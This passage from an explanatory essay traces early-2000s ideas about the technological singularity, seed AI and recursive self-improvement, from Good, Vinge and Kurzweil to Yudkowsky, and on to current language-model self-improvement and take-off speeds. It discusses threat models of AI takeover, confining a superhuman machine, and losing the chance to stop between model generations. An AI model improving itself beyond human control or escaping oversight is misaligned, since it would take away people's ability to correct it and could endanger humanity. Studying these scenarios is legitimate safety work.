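# The technological singularity and seed AI as sources of existential risk in early 2000s futurism

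## The singularity idea and the people who wrote about it around 2000

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human comes into existence and changes the world so much that earlier models of the future fail. Writers have suggested it could come about through improved human brains or close links between people and computers, among other routes, but most of the discussion concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1990s it gained a following among programmers, philosophers and science-fiction readers who met on internet mailing lists. By about 2000, some of them were arguing that a program able to rewrite itself might go from modest ability to something far beyond any person within a short time, and that everybody could die if its makers had got its goals wrong.

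### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. Later writers kept returning to the argument in his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which most of them date to 1965. According to Good's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the text in May 1964.

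I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

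Most of this follows from the definition. People designed the first machine, so a better designer than people should be able to design a better machine. The definition doesn't specify how much better it would be, how long the work would take, or whether the gains would shrink from one round to the next, and most of the later dispute has been about these questions.

Good's remark about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expects people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than work it out on their own. But only a machine already disposed to help would explain this honestly, so the condition assumes much of what it is supposed to secure.

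Good had been blunter a few years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough to design a better one, people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and that the result may be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good had therefore written down the main parts of the later argument (runaway improvement, possible extinction and the importance of the machine's goals) four decades before anyone founded an institute to work on them.

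Good (1962) thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution spent only about the last million years on creatures in human form. In his view, going from the lizard to a human baby would multiply the cost many times over, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. One could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. If he was right, a machine would pass through the whole range of human ability rather quickly, because that range is narrow compared with the progress needed to reach it. However, the time natural selection took over a step may be a poor guide to how hard that step is for an engineer.

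In the 1960s, Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the century ended, and he guessed in the paper's abstract that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction".

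The word "singularity" came from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by a friend and colleague. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. An essential singularity is a kind near which the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. It is unclear whether Ulam meant the technical term.

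Much later writing relies on that one sentence, which is Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann and does not mention intelligent machines. It follows a remark about von Neumann's fear that people might stop valuing abstract science. Von Neumann's 1955 essay in *Fortune*, *Can We Survive Technology?*, is about technological progress in general outgrowing a planet that had become too small and too badly organised for it. He probably had something similar in mind in his conversation with Ulam.

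### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and he had already used the word in a 1983 magazine article and a 1986 novel. His paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, spread more widely. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity*, appeared in the Whole Earth Review that winter. Vinge (1993) claims that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

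Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain itself. Vinge gave the existence of several routes as a further reason for confidence, but this support is weaker than it looks because the first three all depend on computer hardware continuing to improve.

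Vinge based his dates on that same trend. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. At a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants had estimated that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than people generally assumed, in which case the machines of 1992 could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate design work of that complexity. The world would have some very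 powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence, and he wrote that this would seem like a golden age but would also be the end of progress.

Vinge could describe the event only by analogy with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but mostly no faster than natural selection, which tests an idea by whether creatures live or die. People can instead imagine what would happen if they did something, and so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution could. Vinge thought that a mind able to run such imagined trials much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from the lower animals. Progress would speed up, and it would include the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale. He called this a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected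 it to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off while adjusting a few parameters.

The analogy is vivid and makes it plausible that a difference in how minds work can change the pace of everything else. It offers less support for his claim about speed. The rise of humankind took a very long time by human standards, and the suggestion that the next such transition might take only a month or two, or a day or two, rests on the assumptions that machines think fast and that the speed of thought limits progress.

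Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he argued that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a single human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only weak superhumanity.

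Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then working in London, proposed what became the standard definition of superintelligence in a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He defined it as an intellect that is far ahead of even the most gifted people in "practically every field", and he counted scientific creativity, wisdom and social ability among those fields. He left open whether it is conscious and what form it takes, such as a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. The phrase "practically every field" excludes a chess computer, which is superhuman at only one thing. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not single intellects and are clumsy at much that any person does easily.

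Vinge thought no one could prevent the singularity. Even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it, he argued, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He argued from incentives and gave no example of a ban that had failed. His argument also assumes that every step benefits whoever takes it. That seems right for better software in general, but it is less obvious for the last step, which he expected to end the human era. A government that believed him would have a strong reason to stop before that step. He was equally doubtful that people could safely confine a superhuman machine once they had built it.

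Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, but said it might not be the most frightening one. He asked readers to think of the ways people treat animals. In his view, a world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability as components. Some would do nothing but signal processing, while others would be quite human-like but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital.

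Vinge's essay does not explain why a superhuman mind would harm people. He says that Good's machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins, but he takes the argument little further. The comparison shows that a weaker species cannot count on being in charge, but leaves open whether the stronger one would be cruel, kind or indifferent. Vinge hopes people will have some influence at the start, and compares humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche and can choose where to push, though he admits that the right push might not be clear.

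For that reason he spent much of the paper on intelligence amplification, his term for making people themselves smarter with better tools and interfaces. He thought this would be much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had also hoped to find it safer, but by the end he could not say that it was. Amplified individuals could form a sinister elite, and humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might even turn out gentler. This idea assumes that builders choose a machine's character, and the Friendly AI writers, who wanted to give an AI lasting benevolent goals, later based a research programme on that assumption.

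### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for machines that read text aloud, used the same name for a different idea and reached a much larger audience. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most forecasters wrongly assume the coming decades will bring change at today's pace, when the pace is rising. Each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, and people invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful. He believed that technology therefore grows exponentially, and that the rate of exponential growth is itself increasing.

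His best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits, whose steady growth in transistors per chip is known as Moore's Law, were the latest of five technologies on this curve, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each technology gives exponential growth until engineers exhaust it, and then another takes over. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and the curve to continue.

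Kurzweil extended his argument from computing to progress in general, whose rate he believed was doubling every decade. This led to his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its end roughly reproduces this figure. Ten years at double speed make 20 years' worth of progress, the next ten at four times the speed make 40, and five more at eight times make another 40, which gives a century of progress in 25 years, as Kurzweil says. Continued to 2100, the sum comes to 20,460 years. A smooth curve with the same doubling time gives roughly 14,800, so the figure depends somewhat on how one counts. A bigger problem is that progress, unlike computer speed, has no agreed measure, and his estimate of its rate depends on which inventions one chooses to count as milestones.

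Kurzweil describes the singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He added that the rupture is a matter of perspective, because growth stays finite and only looks vertical to people whose brains have not changed. He expected people to merge with their technology and most intelligence to become nonbiological, but thought the resulting civilisation would still be human. He thought the new minds would, with trivial effort, behave like devoted servants to people who stayed as they were. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, put human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045. In an article, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period of very fast change, whereas Vinge had written of an event.

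### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, did the most to turn Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an argument about human survival. By 2007 he was annoyed by the confusion over the term "singularity". His short essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) distinguished three claims that people made under that name and gave a modest and a strong version of each.

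*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's claim. In the modest version, advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that can be used to predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

The *event horizon* is a claim about prediction that Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge. It is named after the boundary of a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. The claim is that humans have been the most intelligent minds on the planet for as long as technology has existed, and that once this changes, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, everything after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as smart as that mind to know what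 it would do.

Yudkowsky, like Good before him, argued for an *intelligence explosion*. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds are better at making minds smarter. In the strong version of the claim, this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to only 0.9 others on average, a single improvement would set off a chain of about ten in all, and then the process would stop. If the average is above one, the process keeps growing until it meets a physical limit.

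Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these ideas support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, extending today's computing curve to 2099 means predicting what happens after machines become smarter than people, which is impossible under the event horizon view. The forecast also conflicts with the intelligence explosion view, because progress should leave the old curve once minds running at the speed of transistors are doing the research.

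The scheme distinguishes the claims well but sorts the writers only roughly, because their texts combine the claims. Vinge took his dates from the hardware trend and quoted Good on the runaway, so his essay contains all three claims. Kurzweil's work is about smooth curves, but it also describes Good's loop. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, whose first achievement is to make themselves more intelligent still.

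It is possible, though, to believe in accelerating change without believing in an intelligence explosion, or the reverse. Someone can believe that technology will go on speeding up for a century, with AI arriving on schedule and spreading through the economy much as electricity did, and see no reason why one machine should ever get far ahead of the rest. Someone else can think that chips are about to stop improving and that most technology is stagnating, and still expect a research group to find a program that improves itself on the hardware it already has. Yudkowsky says on his website that the singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law.

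The event horizon could also occur without a runaway increase in intelligence. Suppose surgeons learned to raise everyone's intelligence well above today's best, but could do it only once. We might still be unable to foresee the world that followed. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected a runaway but thought that people, for all their limits, have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

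The argument for human extinction depends mainly on the intelligence explosion. Accelerating change gives a reason to expect powerful hardware, but progress spread over thousands of firms and laboratories does not put any single machine in a position to decide everyone's fate. The strictest version of the event horizon undermines this argument, because if nothing after superhuman intelligence is predictable, nobody can say whether it would probably kill people or be kind to them. Arguing for danger requires a middle position, in which the outcome can be predicted even when the steps toward it cannot. An amateur has no idea which move IBM's chess computer Deep Blue will play next, but can still be very confident that it will win. Similarly, a person might be unable to guess a superintelligence's plans and yet expect it to achieve its goals.

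Yudkowsky argues that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the motives it started with, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. If so, the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that comes from Earth. Extinction could also happen without an intelligence explosion, for instance if machines slowly took over the economy and left people no means of living. A slow process would give people time to notice and correct a mistake, but writers around 2000 built their case on the fear that people would not have that time.

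The word "singularity" has remained ambiguous. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the singularity had arrived, and described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This is what Yudkowsky called accelerating change. Someone could accept Altman's description and still deny that an intelligence explosion is under way.

### The people, and the machines they had

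Few people took the singularity seriously around 2000, and many of them knew each other, at least by email. Their oldest meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, which dated from the early 1990s and was run by the Extropy Institute, a Californian group around the philosopher Max More. Extropians expected technology to lift the limits on human lifespan and intelligence, and mostly welcomed the prospect. In early 2001 they discussed Kurzweil's essay in a thread on "Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page". Their list of frequently asked questions once gave "singularity" yet another meaning, the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this was a definition without an argument, since it implies nothing about what such a moment would be like.

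The Foresight Institute, which the engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986, focused on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. This bears on the singularity because Drexler's supporters were used to thinking about a technology that could do enormous good and also end the world. Nanotechnology also gave later writers a way to explain how a very intelligent program could act quickly on the physical world.

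Yudkowsky, who was twenty in 2000, posted to the Extropians mailing list and started a smaller list called SL4. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much future a person could contemplate without alarm. In 2000 he also founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about advanced AI sooner. He later came to fear what such a system might do, so the institute changed its aim. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives that aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

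On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, which includes most of what he published on self-improving programs while the idea was new. Those texts are good evidence of what the group believed at the time, but not of his current views.

Bostrom was an academic philosopher who had helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2002 he published the paper that introduced the term "existential risk" for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its long list of such dangers included a badly programmed superintelligence, nuclear war and engineered disease. The list mattered because it put the singularity beside dangers that respectable people already worried about. Much of the public had learned of the worry in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired magazine that robotics, genetic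 engineering and nanotechnology might leave no place for people.

Very little in the AI of 2000 looked like the start of a singularity. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it used special-purpose chips and could only play chess. Decent amateurs still beat the best programs at Go. Dictation software more or less worked once it had been trained on the user's voice. No program could hold an open-ended conversation or reliably identify what was in an ordinary photograph. After two rounds of inflated promises and lost funding, most researchers kept to narrow problems and avoided talk of human-level machines.

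Believers in an explosion replied that programs should be expected to be weak below the threshold, just as a chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.9 but grows at 1.1. This was a fair point, but it made the idea very hard to test, because skeptics could fairly ask what would have counted as evidence against an explosion if the weak AI of 2000 did not.

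## Seed AI, a program that improves its own design

Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to start with a *seed AI*, a program that would begin with modest abilities and do much of its own development. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, he said he had invented the term, and he defined a seed AI as a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the way its parts fit together. It makes itself more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either reaches the limits of its hardware or is intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology.

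These two end points differ in whether the program can keep improving. A program that has made the best possible use of its computer has to stop, or at least wait for a better one, while a program that can direct nanotechnology could build its own hardware and continue. The definition also mixes a description with a forecast, since a program might understand and rewrite its own code but gain very little.

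In September 1998, Yudkowsky put a half-finished draft of *Coding a Transhuman AI* online, with a section on seed AIs. According to his announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he wrote it because Max More had challenged the claim that human-level AI implies AI beyond the human level. He announced a new version in May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (*SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky, 2000). *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001.

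Yudkowsky (2002) gives the fullest account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which defines a seed AI as an AI designed to understand itself, change itself, and improve itself recursively. This definition is looser than the 1999 one because it allows a young seed AI to understand hardly any of its own code. He expected it to begin by tuning small parts of itself against simple measures that its programmers supplied.

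Later summaries left out some of this caution. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that rewrites its own code without human intervention and probably starts with minimal intelligence. In 2002, Yudkowsky had expected people to do nearly all the work in the early stages, and he warned against relying on a program with no intelligence to improve itself. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

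### The proposed design

Yudkowsky thought earlier AI projects had failed because researchers kept looking for a single principle behind intelligence, as physicists look for a single law behind many phenomena. He believed intelligence needs many specialised parts that depend on one another, and he arranged these parts in five levels, each built on the one below.

The lowest level is code, which plays the role of neurons in a brain. The next level is the sensory modalities, systems like sight that pick out edges, shapes and textures, and can run in reverse to produce a mental picture. Programmers could write the modalities directly. The third level is concepts, such as "triangular" and "light bulb", which the system has to learn from experience and store for reuse. A thought combines concepts for a single occasion, for example by applying "triangular" to "light bulb". Deliberation is a sequence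 of thoughts with a purpose, such as working out how a factory might make such a bulb.

Yudkowsky used arithmetic to explain why a designer can't skip a level. A team that didn't know how addition works might try to store every sum as a separate fact. A table for numbers of 32 binary digits would need about 18 billion billion entries, whereas a simple circuit gets every answer by applying a few rules to the digits. Yudkowsky believed AI researchers were making this mistake when they represented a hamburger by a bare label linked to other labels. He admitted that the analogy didn't prove they were.

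Letting the system learn its own concepts has a further advantage in a seed AI, because the rest of the system may be unable to take apart and change concepts that programmers wrote by hand. "What the AI creates, the AI can use and improve," he wrote.

In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out an order of work. The parts would first have to run separately, then together to produce one "choreographed" thought, which the programmers planned in advance but the general machinery carried out. The programmers would write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and see whether the system could form it again in a simulated world where it was useful. He guessed that they could teach the system tic-tac-toe at around this point. Later it would rewrite itself from Flare, a programming language planned for the project, into machine code. The work after that would be more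 like teaching than programming, and he described it as essentially the singularity.

The plan describes billiard balls in much more detail than self-redesign, the most important step. It offers no way to check early on whether a system that had learned tic-tac-toe was on its way to redesigning itself. But Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was the hard part. In a February 2002 message, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, he guessed that it would take about 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10%, and benevolent goals, the subject of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the other 10%. He gave no breakdown of these numbers.

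### What a mind in software might gain

Yudkowsky listed advantages a mind might have if it ran on a computer. The simplest is speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip in 2002 could perform billions of sequential steps in that time. For a long chain of simple steps, such as checking a program line by line, a machine could be millions of times faster.

A chip that performs two billion operations a second is ten million times faster than a single neuron, but the brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at once. If each signal across a connection counts as one operation, as Yudkowsky assumed, the brain can perform up to 20 million billion operations a second, ten million times as many as the chip. On an ordinary computer of 2002, speed would therefore have helped with routine steps, but a program that needed as much computation as a brain would have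 run far slower than a person.

A program can also move to a bigger computer. Yudkowsky pointed out that over five million years, evolution gave humans about six times the prefrontal brain capacity one would expect in a primate. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in 3.9 years, and a project with an impressive result might raise the money for hundreds of times more hardware at once. The extra hardware would let the same program think faster or consider more possibilities, but only if its design could use it.

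People can copy software exactly, so one copy could learn a skill and pass it to all the others, and a program could test a change on a copy before adopting it. Yudkowsky also imagined AIs sharing memories directly, or pooling their hardware into one larger mind. He remarked that six people have a fair advantage over one, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. By that standard, copying an AI gains less than making it more intelligent, since identical copies add labour but are likely to have the same blind spots.

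A seed AI's most important advantage in improving itself is access to its own workings. People can think about their thoughts but cannot inspect a single neuron or watch a memory form. A program could record each step it took and change the procedure behind it. To help it do so, Yudkowsky wanted to give it a *codic cortex*, a sense for code comparable to sight. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explains that a human programmer reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line and gradually works out what the whole does. An AI with this sense would take in all the code at once and notice its patterns as a person notices an edge. It might learn how each line behaves by running it on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones.

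Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI might surpass people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence. That seems possible, but a program that could read all of its own code might still not know which change would make it more intelligent.

Some of the other advantages are doubtful. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI would be as immune to boredom as ordinary computers are, though he warned that it might not be. A reply in Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* argued that almost any intelligent mind could get bored, and would build a machine to do its repetitive work, as people do. *Coding a Transhuman AI* had also promised freedom from human failings and politics. Jim Fehlinger saw this as an old dream of the emotionless machine, out of step with recent thinking about how human intelligence works. Yudkowsky answered his criticism in *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*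 (April 2001).

### One round of self-improvement

Suppose a seed AI measures how quickly its memory comes up with a useful concept. It finds that one algorithm is slowing the search, writes an alternative, and tests both on the same problems. The new algorithm does better, so the AI adopts it. Everything that relies on the AI's memory now works slightly better, including its ability to program. When the AI looks through its code again, it may notice an improvement it missed the first time, perhaps in the memory algorithm itself.

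Yudkowsky called the start of this process *self-encapsulation*. Once the AI has reworked a part of itself, the quality of that part depends partly on the AI's own ability, so a better AI may be able to improve the part again. At first the AI would have reworked only a few small parts, so the second round of gains would be small and the programmers would still be responsible for most of the progress.

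Self-improvement is recursive only if it also raises the ability to make further improvements. Someone who learns to swim has improved herself, but she is no better at learning other things. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Human culture is weakly self-improving, because each discovery helps with the next, but the brains that make the discoveries have stayed roughly the same. In strong self-improvement, the improvements change the system that makes them.

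Strong self-improvement can still stall. Yudkowsky compared it to a ladder on which each rung must reveal enough new opportunities for the AI to reach the next. He wrote that he had no idea at what point an AI could continue without people, or how fast it would improve from there.

He was more confident that if human-level AI is possible, so is a seed AI. He reasoned that improving the AI's code is a programming problem people will already have solved, so an AI as capable as people should be able to work on it. This is a good argument for some self-improvement, but an AI equal to one person would need copies or greater speed to match the whole field that built it.

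John Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, raised another doubt in *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007). If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can by assumption build another, but it doesn't follow that either can keep improving without limit. Chimpanzees learn, he noted, but will never create a chimpanzee-level AI. The average human mind might also lie just below the level at which improvement can continue indefinitely. Hall was still optimistic, because he saw no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn over time. He thought anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build one that emulates that community.

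### Which cases count as recursive

An optimising compiler translates a program into machine instructions and makes it run faster. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it translates and then run it on itself. *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why this recursion achieves little. The compiler must leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so the first pass produces a faster compiler that uses exactly the same optimisations, and a second pass produces the same result.

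The one exception is a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimization it has, since a faster version would get further. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second might bring the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%. The added speed does help the compiler improve itself, but each pass adds only a fifth of what the previous one added, so the total never exceeds 25%.

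EURISKO, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came much closer to the idea of a seed AI. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. For example, it moved from the rule "investigate extreme cases" to investigating cases close to the extremes. It also had rules for inventing and changing rules, and could apply these to themselves. Lenat used it to design computer chips and fleets for a war game called Traveller, in which it became champion without having played a human before. According to Yudkowsky, most of the conceptual effort went into writing the rules in a form that EURISKO could change without usually breaking them.

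EURISKO built on its own gains, because a better rule for finding rules helps to find more of them. But its progress stalled, even though Lenat helped by pruning the rules himself. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that tells people where to look. EURISKO's changes were either blind or came from simple procedures. A reader objected that Lenat had his own theory, which was why he had gone on to Cyc, a project to give a computer common-sense knowledge piece by piece. The move to Cyc suggests Lenat thought EURISKO knew too little about the world.

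Hall reports that many AI researchers called the hope for unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", and that they most often cited EURISKO and Lenat's earlier program AM. He found this ironic because these two programs had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted. The evidence is also thin. Yudkowsky himself wrote that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, and the code was not open to others. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on *LessWrong*, said that, as far as its author knew, nobody had ever confirmed the results. At most, EURISKO shows that a program can work on its own methods of improvement and still stall. We can't infer much from it about a program with far more understanding.

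Ordinary machine learning is usually not recursive. A neural network gets better at recognising photographs, while its training procedure stays as its programmers wrote it. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the types of self-improving software in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) summarise his classification in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Some programs, including some computer viruses, change their code without getting better. Others improve within a fixed framework and meet diminishing returns, which he calls weak recursive self-improvement. In strong recursive self-improvement, a program improves its ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all of today's language models in the weak group.

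The boundary is harder to draw when a model produces its own training data. A better model might write better examples and so train a better successor. But Zhang and colleagues also describe *model collapse*, in which successive models trained on the output of earlier ones become less varied and less accurate.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed the strictest version of the idea in 2003. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the change would be beneficial. It can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, so one change can make the next easier to find. Even so, useful proofs about a complicated program in an unpredictable world may be extremely hard to find. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical systems rely on tests instead of proofs. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites the code that surrounds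 a language model, but still depends on benchmarks and criteria that people designed.

An *upload*, a human mind running as software made from a detailed brain scan, would not be a seed AI in the 2002 sense, because nobody designed the brain for self-modification. It might still improve itself recursively. An uploaded neuroscientist running ten times faster than before could do ten years of research in one and reach the next improvement sooner, but she may never have an idea that was beyond her at normal speed. Hall separates speed from the ability to learn for this reason, even though he calculates that ten years of hardware progress would make a human-level program 1,000 times as fast. If she instead altered her brain to understand brains better, her later work would also be of higher quality. She would have to find such a change among a hundred billion neurons that did not evolve to be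 readable, and many of her attempts would probably do harm.

A company's AI models can help build their successors without any program rewriting itself. A model writes code or suggests experiments, and the people and computers around it produce a new model. If the new model is better at this work, it gives more help in building the next one. Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, similarly envisioned a team whose tools would help it make better tools. In a debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson considered an imaginary company of this kind, UberTool, and gave reasons why such cycles usually run out.

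Hanson had also asked why Engelbart did not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that a computer might give someone a 10% advantage on some problems, but people still had to do most of the work, and a computer mouse does not design better mice. The outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. One reader asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when so many inventions make further inventions easier. Yudkowsky thought what matters is how much of a gain goes into making better tools, which makes recursion a matter of degree. There is then no sharp line between a mouse, which helps its designers a little, and a model that does most of the work on its successor.

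### From one program to a research process

The 2002 design assumed that an AI's intelligence would lie largely in code that someone could read and rewrite. Most of what a large language model can do depends instead on its weights, the huge set of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can say what most of them are for. The code that people write is short by comparison, and a model could understand all of it and still have little idea how to make itself more intelligent. Large gains usually require further training or a new model, along with data, many chips and decisions about what to try.

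Researchers have therefore looked for self-improvement in several places. Zhang and colleagues distinguish systems that change a model's instructions, its store of memories and skills, its weights, or the code around it. They report that improvement soon levels off in most of these systems. For example, when a model criticises and revises its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds. They suggest that lasting improvement requires *introspection*, the ability of a system to simulate its own workings and direct changes at them, and they find no evidence that current models can do this fully.

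Yudkowsky required a seed AI to understand its own source code. Zhang and colleagues prove that programs with a similar kind of introspection can exist, but only propose that a self-improving AI would need it. A company can test whether a new model is better without knowing what each weight does. If its models take over more and more of that work, the company could keep improving them even though no single model understands itself.

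By 2026 people also used "recursive self-improvement" for this wider process, which involves many models, researchers and computers. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that July, Martin Schlak (2026) reported that some companies saw a breakthrough approaching and were raising hundreds of millions for it. Schlak also reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not think anyone had achieved recursive self-improvement yet. Whether anyone has depends partly on the definition. No language model meets the 1999 definition, since none understands and redesigns itself to ever higher intelligence, but in the wider sense the loop begins as soon as one model's help makes the next model more helpful.

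Yudkowsky expected people and machines to share the work for a time. The AI would start out no more useful than an optimising compiler, then improve a handful of its own parts, and later take over a significant share of the work while people still supplied nearly all the creativity. After that it would make roughly the same kinds of improvement as its programmers, who would still be better at it. He thought of these as stages in the growth of one program. When a company develops AI models, by contrast, a different model replaces the old one, and people can examine it before they let it work on the next. This gives them a chance to stop, which they might never get with a program that rewrites itself on its own computer. That chance is less useful if they leave the examination to the models as well.

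## Hard and soft take-off

Writers on AI call the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a *take-off*. A hard take-off lasts hours to months, which is too short for people to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. A soft take-off lasts years or decades, so a chance to stop between one model and the next is more useful.

These definitions use time rather than the shape of a curve, which helps because intelligence has no agreed scale and the shape depends on the scale chosen. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses chess programs as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Their Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The number of months between one program and a better one is the same on either scale.

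### Why early writers expected a fast rise

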